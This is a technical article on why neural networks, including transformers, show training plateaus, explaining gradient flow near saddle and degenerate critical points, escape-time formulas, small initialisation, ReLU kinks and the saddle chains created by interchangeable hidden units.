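# How transformers leave training plateaus: saddle points, degenerate critical points and symmetry breaking

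## Plateaus, critical points and the parts of a transformer

A training plateau is a stretch of a neural network's training in which the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, hardly changes. Training adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent. At each step, a computer works out which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest, and makes that change. In many networks, the loss falls in steps instead of smoothly. It stays flat, drops within a short time, and stays flat again at a lower level. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, often behave this way in controlled experiments. Mathematicians have a fairly general explanation, based on settings of the weights at which the slope of the loss is zero.

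In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) trained six kinds of small network and found the staircase in all of them. During the middle plateau, each network computed something that a single unit (one neuron, one convolutional kernel or one attention head) could have computed. After the next drop, it used two units.

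In transformers, the height of each step in the loss can also indicate what the model has learned. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) used artificial sequences in which each token (a word, word piece or symbol that a language model reads and predicts) depended on the three before it. The loss levelled off at the values for predictors that use none, one or two of those three tokens. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trained GPT-2-style transformers on an artificial grammar and calculated the loss at every stage from the grammar itself.

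Plateaus are not inevitable. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), the loss pauses at an intermediate value for some random grammars, but for sparse ones it falls to its final value without pausing. The loss can also drop suddenly without any single part of the network changing suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, cites experiments in which many attention heads improve gradually and only their combined effect changes sharply.

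### Gradient flow and critical points

Gradient descent moves in steps of finite size, which makes exact statements awkward. Theorists therefore let the step size shrink towards zero. The result is gradient flow, a differential equation for the list of all weights θ:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare simplifying limits in deep learning to those in physics, where the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles but still describes a real parcel of gas.

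Under gradient flow, the weights move at a speed equal to the size of the loss gradient. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, so weights placed exactly on one never move. Weights that come close to one move very slowly, so the loss curve plateaus.

What happens next depends on how the loss curves around the critical point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular axes, positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. Two weights, x and y, are enough to show the main cases, each with a critical point at the origin.

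For L = x² + y² the eigenvalues are 2 and 2. The loss rises in every direction, and the origin is a minimum.

The Hessian of L = x² − y² has eigenvalues 2 and −2. The loss rises along x and falls along y, so the origin is a saddle point. Gradient flow draws x back to zero and drives y away from it, according to dy/dt = 2y. A small displacement in y grows exponentially, which makes y an unstable direction. Linearisation replaces the gradient with the Hessian times the displacement from the critical point. This is exact for L, but for a realistic loss it is an approximation that is good only near the critical point.

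For L = x² − y⁴, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0. A critical point whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue is called degenerate. The origin is still a saddle point because the loss falls along y, but linearisation gives dy/dt = 0 and so predicts no escape. The true equation is dy/dt = 4y³, which at y = 0.01 is 5,000 times slower than at the ordinary saddle. L = x² + y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin, but the origin is now a minimum. The second derivatives are therefore not enough to determine whether a way out exists here, and higher-order terms are needed.

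### From tokens to a loss

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer with one layer and four weight matrices, few enough to follow by hand.

The first matrix, W₀, holds the token embeddings. It has one row for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of m numbers. The space of these vectors is called the hidden space. A sequence of s tokens becomes a sequence of s vectors, z₁ to zₛ.

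Attention then mixes these vectors. The query weights W_Q turn the vector at position i into a query, zᵢW_Q, and the key weights W_K turn the vector at position j into a key, zⱼW_K. The dot product of the two is a score for how much position j should count at position i. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at position i is the weighted average of all the vectors zⱼ. If all the scores are equal, it is the plain average.

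The output projection W₁ (in larger models, the unembedding matrix) turns the averaged vector at the last position into d numbers, the logits, one for each candidate token. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training data. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 at a probability of 0.01.

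Unlike the one-layer model, full-size transformers have many layers, several attention heads in each, a separate value matrix inside attention, feed-forward networks and normalisation. They also have residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step unchanged. Without these connections, the current token in the one-layer model can influence the prediction only through attention. This matters for the theory because, if attention is a plain average over a long sequence, the result is practically the same whichever token came last.

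### Unigram and bigram prediction

A unigram predictor ignores the context and uses each token's overall frequency as its probability. A bigram predictor gives the probabilities of the next token given the current one. Chen and colleagues use data from a Markov chain, a random process where the next token depends only on the current one, which makes the gap between the two predictors easy to compute. Their chain repeats the current token with some fixed probability and otherwise draws a token according to fixed frequencies.

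Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, with frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that the chain repeats the current token half the time before any fresh draw. After A, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After B they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and after C they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The average cross-entropy for three predictors is then:

| Predictor | What it uses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
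| Uniform | nothing | 1.10 |
| Unigram | overall frequencies | 0.95 |
| Bigram | the current token | 0.74 |

The first value, ln 3, is also the loss of a transformer whose weights are all zero, since equal logits give equal probabilities. The last is the lowest loss any predictor can reach on this chain. If training goes through these solutions in order and spends a long time near each, the loss curve has plateaus at 1.10, 0.95 and 0.74.

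Large language models acquire these statistics in the same order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved training states of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then probabilities based on longer runs of up to five words. This is evidence about the sequence of solutions, but it does not establish that training paused at each of them, because the study measured correlation with each kind of predictor, not whether the loss was flat.

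### Rank and embedding directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. If three tokens have the embeddings (3, 6), (1, 2) and (1, 2), the embedding matrix has rank one, because every row is a multiple of (1, 2). The embeddings all lie on one line through the origin, so they differ only in a single number, their position on the line, and the last two have the same position. Below, an embedding direction means a direction in the hidden space along which token embeddings have non-negligible size, and this example has one.

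One direction is enough for unigram prediction. The hidden vector can be the same at every position, as long as the output projection maps it to logits equal to the log token frequencies, up to a constant. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in large models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, where a single direction of the unembedding matrix reproduces the token frequencies of the training text. This direction is absent at the start of training. In the Pythia models, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, the reconstruction error fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred steps.

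Bigram prediction in the three-token example requires the embeddings to spread into a second direction. If they all lie on one line through the origin, attention, which averages them, can only produce multiples of one vector. The logits are then always multiples of one fixed list of three numbers. The most likely token is the one with the largest number in the list when the multiplier is positive, and the one with the smallest when it is negative. The model can therefore favour at most two different tokens, but the chain requires it to favour A after A, B after B and C after C. Adjusting attention cannot remove this limit.

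In practice weights are never exactly on a line, so researchers use softer measures than rank. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) divided by the largest squared value. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 has rank two but a stable rank of 1.01. Researchers also use the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Early in the plateau, the average cosine similarity between the model's hidden vectors at different output positions reached about 0.95, excluding the first position, which the model had already learned to predict. This similarity fell as performance improved.

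### Why theorists start from small weights

Before training, the weights need some starting values, usually random ones. Small initialisation means drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation ε. Most of the theory assumes it, for reasons that a network with only two weights makes plain. Let the network multiply its input by a and then by b, and let the correct output for an input of 1 be 1. With a squared-error loss,

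L = ½(1 − ab)²

The slopes with respect to a and b are −b(1 − ab) and −a(1 − ab). Both are zero when a = b = 0. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle point. The loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. If both weights start at 0.01, each initially moves at a speed of about 0.01. If they start at 0.5, the speed is 0.375 and there is practically no plateau.

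The one-layer transformer has the same structure, since every weight acts on the output only in a product with others. All-zero weights are a critical point, and small initialisation starts the network close to it, which makes the first stage of training calculable. The logits involve the product of two small matrices and are of order ε², while the attention scores involve four and are of order ε⁴. With ε = 0.01, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, ignoring factors that depend on the matrix sizes. Because the attention scores are so small, attention starts out as an almost perfect plain average. For a related one-layer model, Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, expanded the loss in powers of ε and found that the leading term that depends on the weights does not contain the query and key weights. These stay nearly still while the other matrices condense, meaning that the rows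 of each matrix line up along a common direction.

Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus get shorter as the starting weights get larger, because the weights no longer pass as close to the saddle points. In very wide networks with conventional scaling, each weight barely moves during training, although the output changes a great deal. Simon and colleagues describe this regime, which is usually called lazy. Its equations are easier to solve, but the network's internal representations hardly change, so it explains little about how a new embedding direction appears.

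A fair objection to theories that assume small initialisation is that people usually train language models from a larger one. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the two scales in conventional models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, with up to 3 billion. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, the standard deviation of the initial weights is about 0.022 at the standard scale and about 0.0005 at their small scale. At the small scale, the rows of the weight matrices aligned early in training, and the stable rank dropped steeply before rising again. They saw no such phase at the standard scale. The small scale also gave a lower loss, so it is of some practical interest, but a theory that assumes it does not necessarily apply to models initialised at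 the standard scale.

Within that regime, the problem is to explain what keeps the weights near a few directions and what makes a new direction grow. In the three-token example, a network with one embedding direction can stay at a loss of 0.95 even though other weights would bring the loss close to 0.74.

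## How gradient flow stalls at a saddle point and then leaves it

Suppose that training has brought the weights close to a critical point. Write Δ for their displacement from it, |Δ| for the length of that displacement and H for the Hessian at the critical point. The gradient vanishes at the point itself, so a Taylor expansion of gradient flow begins with the linear term:

dΔ/dt = −HΔ + terms of order |Δ|²

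Linearisation keeps only −HΔ. Because H is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and the linear equation separates into one equation for each. Let μᵢ be minus the eigenvalue that belongs to vᵢ, so that μᵢ is positive where the loss curves downwards, and let cᵢ be the component of the starting displacement along vᵢ. The solution is

Δ(t) = c₁·exp(μ₁t)·v₁ + c₂·exp(μ₂t)·v₂ + …

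Components with a negative μᵢ shrink towards zero, and those with a positive μᵢ grow exponentially. Let μ be the largest of the μᵢ, and suppose that it is positive. If the starting component along its eigenvector has size ε, then after time t it has size ε·exp(μt), and it reaches a fixed size r when

t = (1/μ)·ln(r/ε)

This is the escape time. It depends only weakly on ε, since starting ten times closer to the saddle adds just 2.3/μ. The curvature μ has a larger effect, and halving it doubles the escape time.

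Most of the growth barely changes the loss. A displacement x along the unstable direction lowers the loss by about ½μx². With μ = 1 and an initial displacement ε = 0.0001, the displacement takes 9.2 units of time to reach 1. Halfway through, it has grown a hundredfold, to 0.01, but the loss has fallen by only 0.00005. The sudden drop at the end of the plateau is the last part of exponential growth that began at the start.

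The same solution shows why the weights leave in a particular direction. Suppose a second unstable direction has a smaller growth rate, μ − ρ, and both components start at ε. The ratio of the slower component to the faster one shrinks as exp(−ρt), and it equals ε to the power ρ/μ when the faster component reaches 1. If the slower component grows at half the rate, the ratio is 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and 0.01 for ε = 0.0001, so the displacement points nearly along the faster direction. If it grows at nine tenths of the rate, the ratios are 0.63 and 0.40, so the displacement is poorly aligned with that direction. The weights leave nearly along a single direction only if there is a clear gap between the growth rates or the starting components are extremely small.

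### How long the approximation holds

All of this assumes that the neglected terms stay negligible while the displacement grows by a factor of a hundred or more. In Lemma 3.1 of *Focus and Dilution*, Chen and colleagues bound the error. They consider a flow dθ/dt = F(θ), where F is twice continuously differentiable and is zero at the critical point. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of F at that point. For gradient flow, J = −H. The lemma assumes that within some distance r of the critical point, F differs from JΔ by at most M|Δ|², for a constant M. The weights start at a distance ε of at most r/2. Then, for as long as the linearised displacement stays below r/2,

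|true displacement − linearised displacement| ≤ C·ε²·exp(2μt)

where C depends on J and M but not on ε. The linearised displacement is itself about ε·exp(μt), so the relative error is about C times the displacement. At a displacement of 0.01 the approximation is good to about C per cent. Once the displacement is of order one, the bound no longer says anything useful, but by then the escape is practically over.

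The proof treats the neglected terms, R, as a stream of small pushes. The true displacement satisfies

Δ(t) = exp(Jt)·Δ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(J(t−s))·R(Δ(s)) ds

The matrix exp(Jt) carries a displacement forward by a time t under the linear equation, so the first term is the linearised solution and the integral is the error. Under gradient flow, a push at time s grows by a factor of at most exp(μ(t−s)) by time t. If we assume that the true displacement never exceeds 2ε·exp(μs), the push at time s is at most 4Mε²·exp(2μs), and the integral is at most (4M/μ)·ε²·exp(2μt). While this bound is smaller than ε·exp(μt), the true displacement is below 2ε·exp(μt), so the assumption cannot fail before the bound reaches ε·exp(μt). This bootstrap argument requires a positive μ, because with μ = 0 the same integral gives an error of order ε²t, which keeps growing while the linear solution does not.

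The lemma also covers alignment. It requires that J be symmetric, that its largest eigenvalue μ belong to only one eigenvector, that every other eigenvalue be at most μ − ρ, and that the start have a non-zero component along the top eigenvector. Up to constants, the part of the displacement that lies off the top eigenvector, divided by the part along it, is then at most

exp(−ρt) + ε·exp(μt)

The first term comes from the slower directions and shrinks with time, while the second comes from the neglected terms and grows, so the guarantee is strongest partway through the escape. At half the escape time, the two terms are ε^(ρ/2μ) and √ε, which both tend to zero as ε does.

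### Two weights, solved exactly

The two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)² is simple enough to compare the approximation with the truth. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that a + b grows at the rate 1 − ab and that a − b decays at the same rate. Near the origin this rate is close to 1, as the Hessian's eigenvalues of 1 and −1 require. If both weights start at ε, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys the logistic equation du/dt = 2u(1 − u). Its solution is

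u(t) = ε²·exp(2t) / (1 − ε² + ε²·exp(2t))

The product reaches ½ when t = ½·ln(1/ε² − 1), which for small ε is practically ln(1/ε). That is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 9.2 for ε = 0.0001. In gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, it would be about 4,600 and 9,200 steps. For ε = 0.01 the course of the escape is as follows:

| Time | Weight a, linearised | Weight a, exact | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
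| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.479 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 1.484 | 0.829 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 4.034 | 0.971 | 0.002 |

At time 3 the weight has grown almost twentyfold and the linearised value is off by 0.004. Lemma 3.1 allows a larger error, since ε²·exp(2t) is 0.04 at that point. The actual error is smaller because this loss has no cubic terms at the origin. Later the linearised weight grows without bound, while the real one approaches 1. The estimated escape time is still only slightly off. The linearised weight reaches 0.71 (the value at which ab = ½) 0.35 time units too early, and this gap is the same for every small ε.

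In the exact solution, a smaller starting value ε also lengthens the plateau but does not change the shape of the drop in the loss. The product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 if ε = 0.01 and 8.1 if ε = 0.0001. It then takes 2.2 units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever the value of ε.

These equations are older than the transformer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014), in *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning*, solved them as part of a theory of deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn and have no nonlinear step in between. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but the weights multiply one another, so its training is nonlinear and has plateaus. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably aligned starting weights, a linear network with one hidden layer splits into independent two-weight networks. There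 is one for each singular direction of the correlations between inputs and outputs, and the strength s of that correlation takes the place of the target 1. The time for the product to grow from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (1/2s)·ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

Setting s = 1, u₀ = ε² and u₁ = ½ gives the 4.6 and 9.2 above. A correlation twice as strong reaches half its final value after 2.5 units instead of 4.6, so the network learns stronger correlations first, and each follows its own S-shaped curve. Saxe and colleagues also used the fact that a² − b² never changes during training, which confines the two weights to a hyperbola. Most nonlinear networks have no such closed-form solution, so a lemma that describes only the neighbourhood of a critical point is often the best tool available.

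### Starts and eigenvalues that break the argument

The escape formula contains the starting point's component along the unstable direction, not its distance from the saddle, and the two can be very different. If the two-weight network starts with a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, then a + b stays at zero, so the weights converge to the saddle and never escape. With a = 0.01 and b = −0.0099 they escape, but the product takes 9.9 units of time to reach ½ instead of 4.6, even though the weights are almost the same size as before.

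A random start makes this unlikely in two dimensions. If a and b are independent normal draws with standard deviation ε, the component along the unstable direction is smaller than ε/100 less than 1% of the time, and even a component of ε/100 delays the escape by only 4.6 units of time. Symmetric starts are more serious, because two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients. Their component along the direction that would separate them is exactly zero, and gradient flow keeps it at zero. Minibatch noise can sometimes supply a missing component.

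A random start also helps less when there are many saddles in a row. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites earlier results showing that gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a saddle with an unstable direction, but can take exponentially long to get past a series of such saddles without added noise. Escape can take this long because a direction that is unstable at the next saddle may be stable at the current one. The weights' component along that direction then shrinks exponentially while they remain near the current saddle, so they take longer to leave the next one.

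Alignment with a single vector also requires that the top eigenvalue not be repeated. For example, a network with two hidden units has output a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and its target is again 1. At the origin, both units have growth rate 1. If the weights of one unit start at 0.02 and those of the other at 0.01, both pairs grow by the same factor at all times, so their 2 to 1 ratio persists up to the minimum. The loss is symmetric in the two units, so only their initial weights determine how much each contributes to the output, which is 0.8 and 0.2 at the minimum.

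The one-layer transformer has this feature at the origin. The linearised equations of Chen and colleagues treat every dimension of the hidden space alike, so with m hidden dimensions, m independent eigenvectors share the largest growth rate. They describe the system as having a single unstable direction, which is not literally true, but their conclusion that the embeddings condense to rank one still holds. This is because in every combination of these eigenvectors, each token's embedding is a multiple of one common vector, and the multiplier is proportional to the token's frequency in the data. The random initialisation determines the common vector. The alignment part of Lemma 3.1 therefore needs a small amendment here, because the displacement aligns with its own projection onto the span of the m eigenvectors rather than with a vector known in advance.

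This kind of escape requires a positive eigenvalue. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* notes that the Hessian at the origin may not provide one in deep nonlinear networks. Escape then depends on higher-order terms and follows a different law.

### Kinks and ReLU networks

Smoothness looks like a technical condition, but without it the plateau itself can disappear. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a simple example with two weights:

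g(u₁, u₂) = (u₁|u₂| − 1)²

The point (1, 0) is a critical point in the generalised sense used for functions with kinks, where a set of slopes replaces the gradient and a point is critical if this set contains zero. Along u₂ the loss near this point is about 1 − 2|u₂|. It is shaped like a roof, with a slope of 2 on either side of the ridge, whereas a smooth saddle levels off at the top. Weights that start just beside the ridge therefore move away at full speed immediately. Kumar and Haupt start them at (1 + δ, δ) and prove that, for every δ between 0 and 0.1, they are at least 0.09 away from (1, 0) after 0.1 units of time. Even a tiny δ therefore does not delay the escape beyond 0.1 units, whereas growth from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.09 at a smooth saddle with μ = 1 would take about 20.6 units.

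This matters for networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z and so have a kink at zero. Since |u₂| is ReLU(u₂) + ReLU(−u₂), the function g is the loss of a tiny ReLU network with shared weights. But training from a small initialisation could not reach this saddle, because gradient flow on g keeps u₁² − u₂² constant, and this quantity is 1 at (1, 0) but close to zero at a small initialisation. The example therefore refutes the claim that every saddle causes a long plateau, but does not show that ReLU networks lack plateaus.

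Multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive number c multiplies its output by c² and the output's derivatives with respect to the weights by c. Near the origin, the gradient is therefore at most proportional to the size of the weights, even though ReLU has a kink at zero. This means the weights can grow no faster than exponentially, so if they start at size ε, escaping takes at least a constant multiple of ln(1/ε) in time.

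Because of the kinks, there is no single Hessian at the origin, so the description by eigenvectors no longer applies. Kumar and Haupt replace it with a correlation function, which measures how well the network's output lines up with the targets while the weights are tiny. They prove that if the initial weights are small enough, the weights either turn towards a direction in which this correlation is stationary on the unit sphere or become much smaller. There can be several such directions, and the initial weights determine which one is approached. In an example with 20 squared-ReLU neurons, the neurons' directions settled while the loss barely changed.

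For the theorem, Kumar and Haupt assume a start from which the path is unique. Smooth flows do not need this assumption, but a trajectory that begins on a kink may have more than one possible path. When the flow climbs the function u₁|u₂|, for example, a trajectory that begins at (1, 0) can stay there for any length of time and then leave, and every such path satisfies the flow equation. Kumar and Haupt prove that for this function the path is unique from every start except those on the half-line where u₂ = 0 and u₁ > 0. They leave open whether the path is unique from almost all starts in general two-layer ReLU networks.

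At later saddles, where some neurons are already large, the usual argument can fail if a large neuron's input weights are exactly at right angles to a training example, because that example then sits on the neuron's kink. If no large neuron is in this position, the loss is smooth in the large neurons' weights nearby and the argument applies to them. Averaging the loss over a continuous range of inputs also removes the problem, because the kink from any single input then has no effect on the average. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by training two ReLU neurons to imitate two others, the teachers, with normally distributed inputs and an angle of at most 90 degrees between the teachers. Every critical point at which both trained neurons are non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle whose Hessian has a strictly negative eigenvalue,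 and therefore an unstable direction.

When the initial weights are small, both neurons first turn towards the line halfway between the teachers and approach a saddle there. They then separate, typically one towards each teacher. For a specially structured initialization, Li and colleagues show that the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. This fits the linear picture, because a random vector of fixed length in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, and the escape time depends on the logarithm of that component. It is therefore reasonable to expect the logarithmic law at most saddles in ReLU networks, but the size of the initial weights alone does not guarantee it, so it has to be checked at each saddle.

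### Where the escape leads

Lemma 3.1 applies only near a saddle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its error bound is too loose to cover the path to the next saddle, and they prove a separate estimate for the first such path in their model. By this estimate, the parts of the embedding and output matrices that lie off the condensed direction remain of order ε while that direction grows to full size. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) reports a stronger result for deep linear networks. In the limit of vanishing initialisation, the layers stay aligned along the entire escape path, not just near the origin.

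Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, follow the weights further for a broad class of networks whose output grows with the square of the weights and whose gradient is continuous. This excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows its square, whose gradient is continuous even though its second derivative is not. If the starting direction leads to a strict local maximum of the correlation function on the unit sphere, and the value N at that maximum is positive, then escape from a start of size δ takes time ln(1/δ)/(2N) plus a bounded amount. In the two-weight network the correlation is ab and its maximum on the unit circle is ½, so the formula again gives ln(1/δ). After the escape, paths whose starting directions lead to the same maximum stay close to one common curve for any fixed length of time, provided δ is small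 enough. The curve may end at another saddle.

Their example of this has the loss

(w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)²

Near the origin, w₁ grows at the rate 16 and w₂ at the rate 4. Suppose both start at about 0.0007, so that δ = 0.001. In the exact solution, w₁² reaches half its final value after 0.50 units of time, and w₂² does so after 1.81. In between, the weights stay close to the saddle at (2, 0), and the loss, which began at 17, stays near 1 before falling to zero. The wait at this saddle is shorter than it would be for weights starting at a distance δ from it, because w₂ had already grown from order δ to order δ^(3/4) while w₁ was leaving the origin.

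## Why networks have chains of saddle points, and what decides which direction grows next

With the loss (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)², the weights move from one saddle to another because each weight has its own target. Neural networks have chains of saddles for the more general reason that their layers consist of many units of the same kind, so a wide network can compute anything a narrower one can. When a narrow network is at its lowest loss, some setting of a wider network's weights computes the same function and also has zero gradient, even if other settings would give the wider network a much lower loss.

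### Interchangeable hidden units

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, found plateaus of this kind in a model with exact equations. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Both networks sum the outputs of their hidden units, which apply an S-shaped function similar to tanh. Training changes only the student's input weights. The inputs are random vectors with N components, and each example is used once. When N is large, the error depends only on the overlaps (dot products) among the weight vectors of the student's and teacher's hidden units, and these overlaps obey a closed set of differential equations.

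With three hidden units in each network, the error soon levels off. On this plateau, every student unit has nearly the same overlap with every teacher unit, so none has specialised. Saad and Solla calculated the critical point that causes the plateau, for a small learning rate and K mutually perpendicular teacher vectors of length one. At this point the student's weight vectors are all identical, with a squared length of 1/(2K − 1) and an overlap of 1/√(K(2K − 1)) with every teacher vector. For K = 3 these are 0.2 and 0.26, and the error is 0.0203.

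The student escapes when each of its units moves towards one teacher vector and away from the others. To first order this leaves the error unchanged. The displacement grows by a factor of e in the time

τ = (π/2K)·√(2K − 1)·(2K + 1)^(3/2)

where one unit of time is N/η examples and η is the learning rate. This gives 21.7 for K = 3 and about 2πK for large K, so wider networks escape more slowly from the same initial asymmetry. In the simulation the initial overlaps between different vectors were at most 10⁻¹². A difference of that size needs about 28 times τ to reach order one.

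The saddle points arise from a symmetry in the weights, because exchanging two hidden units does not change the output. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break this symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are correlated. In the limit of a low learning rate, they found no plateau with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the network's output. The length of a plateau depends on the training method as well as on the loss.

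### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that a critical point of a network with H − 1 hidden units always gives critical points of the same network with H units. Their argument needs only the slopes of the loss. Consider a network with one output, f(x) = Σ vᵢφ(x; uᵢ), where uᵢ are the input weights of unit i, φ(x; uᵢ) is what the unit computes and vᵢ is its output weight. Then

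∂L/∂vᵢ = ⟨ℓ′·φ(x; uᵢ)⟩

∂L/∂uᵢ = vᵢ·⟨ℓ′·∂φ(x; uᵢ)/∂uᵢ⟩

Here ℓ′ is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the output, and the angle brackets denote an average over the training data.

Suppose all these slopes are zero, and we split a unit with input weights u and output weights v into two units. Both have input weights u, and their output weights are λv and (1 − λ)v. The network's output doesn't change for any input, so ℓ′ doesn't change either. The slopes for the two sets of output weights both equal the old slope for v, and the slopes for the two sets of input weights are λ and 1 − λ times the old slope for u. These are all zero, so the wider network is at a critical point too. This is true for every λ, so the critical points form a line.

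Fukumizu and Amari also worked out which points on the line are saddles. In directions that move the two units' input weights apart, the curvature of the loss is proportional to λ(1 − λ)A, where A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the data and on the unit that was split. If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the whole line consists of saddles. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If they are all negative, the reverse is true. This holds when the narrow network was at a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian.

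Gradient flow that reaches one of these local minima stops there. When training uses one example at a time, the weights fluctuate and drift along the segment of local minima, where the loss is constant, until they happen to reach the saddles beyond its end. In a simulation with three tanh units and 100 training examples, this took about 50,000 passes through the data. Unlike the exponential escape described above, this escape depends on noise. But Fujiwara (2020) found regions of the same kind of line that attract the weights under stochastic gradient descent and make learning much slower than it is without noise.

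These traps may be less of a concern for language models, because Fukumizu and Amari's local minima require a single output and language models have many. With several outputs, each unit has a vector of output weights. Two units with the same input weights compute the same function as one unit whenever their output vectors add up to its output vector, even if the two vectors point in different directions. Most of these combinations are not critical points. Each critical point on the line therefore has points next to it with the same loss and a non-zero gradient. The loss can both rise and fall from those points, so every point on the line is a saddle.

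There are a great many such saddles. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) cites a theorem by Simsek and colleagues (2021) on how the solutions of a network with r neurons reappear in one with m neurons. If no network with fewer than r neurons computes the same function, the copies form flat families of dimension m − r. For example, a one-neuron solution has 49-dimensional families of copies in a network of 50 neurons. If the original solution has an unstable direction, so does every copy.

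### Four embeddings and four invariant manifolds

Zhang and colleagues extended this construction from neurons to convolutional kernels and attention heads. In an attention head, the query and key weights correspond to the input weights u, and the value matrix corresponds to the output weights v. Copying a unit and dividing its output weights between the copies works for every architecture of this form. Three more constructions work if the unit's output depends on u in a suitable way. Each construction has a corresponding relation between weights, which gradient flow preserves once it holds exactly.

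| Property of the unit | A new unit that leaves the network at a critical point | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Copies the input weights of an existing unit and takes over part of its output weights | Two units have equal weights |
| Computes zero for some input weights u₀ | Has input weights u₀ and zero output weights | A unit has input weights u₀ and zero output weights |
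| Scales in proportion to its input weights, as linear and ReLU units do | Has multiples of an existing unit's weights, and the existing unit's output weights change to compensate | The weights of two units are proportional |
| Is linear in its input weights | Has linear combinations of several units' weights, and their output weights change to compensate | The weights of one unit are a linear combination of those of others |

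For ReLU units, the factor that multiplies the input weights must not be negative, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

The set of all weights that satisfy one of these relations is an invariant manifold. The proof is shortest for two units with equal weights. Gradient flow changes vᵢ and uᵢ at minus the slopes given above. If u₁ = u₂ and v₁ = v₂, the expressions for the two units are identical, so

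d(v₁ − v₂)/dt = 0 and d(u₁ − u₂)/dt = 0

The path on which the two units stay equal therefore satisfies the gradient flow equation. When φ is smooth, the equation has only one solution from each starting point, so units that start equal stay equal.

On an invariant manifold, the network has more units than it needs to compute its function. One unit with twice the output weights can replace two equal units. If each unit's output scales in proportion to its input weights, and the second unit's weights are γ times the first's, a single unit can replace both, with output weights 1 + γ² times the first's. The effective width is the smallest number of units that could compute the network's current function, and each additional relation among the weights lowers it by one.

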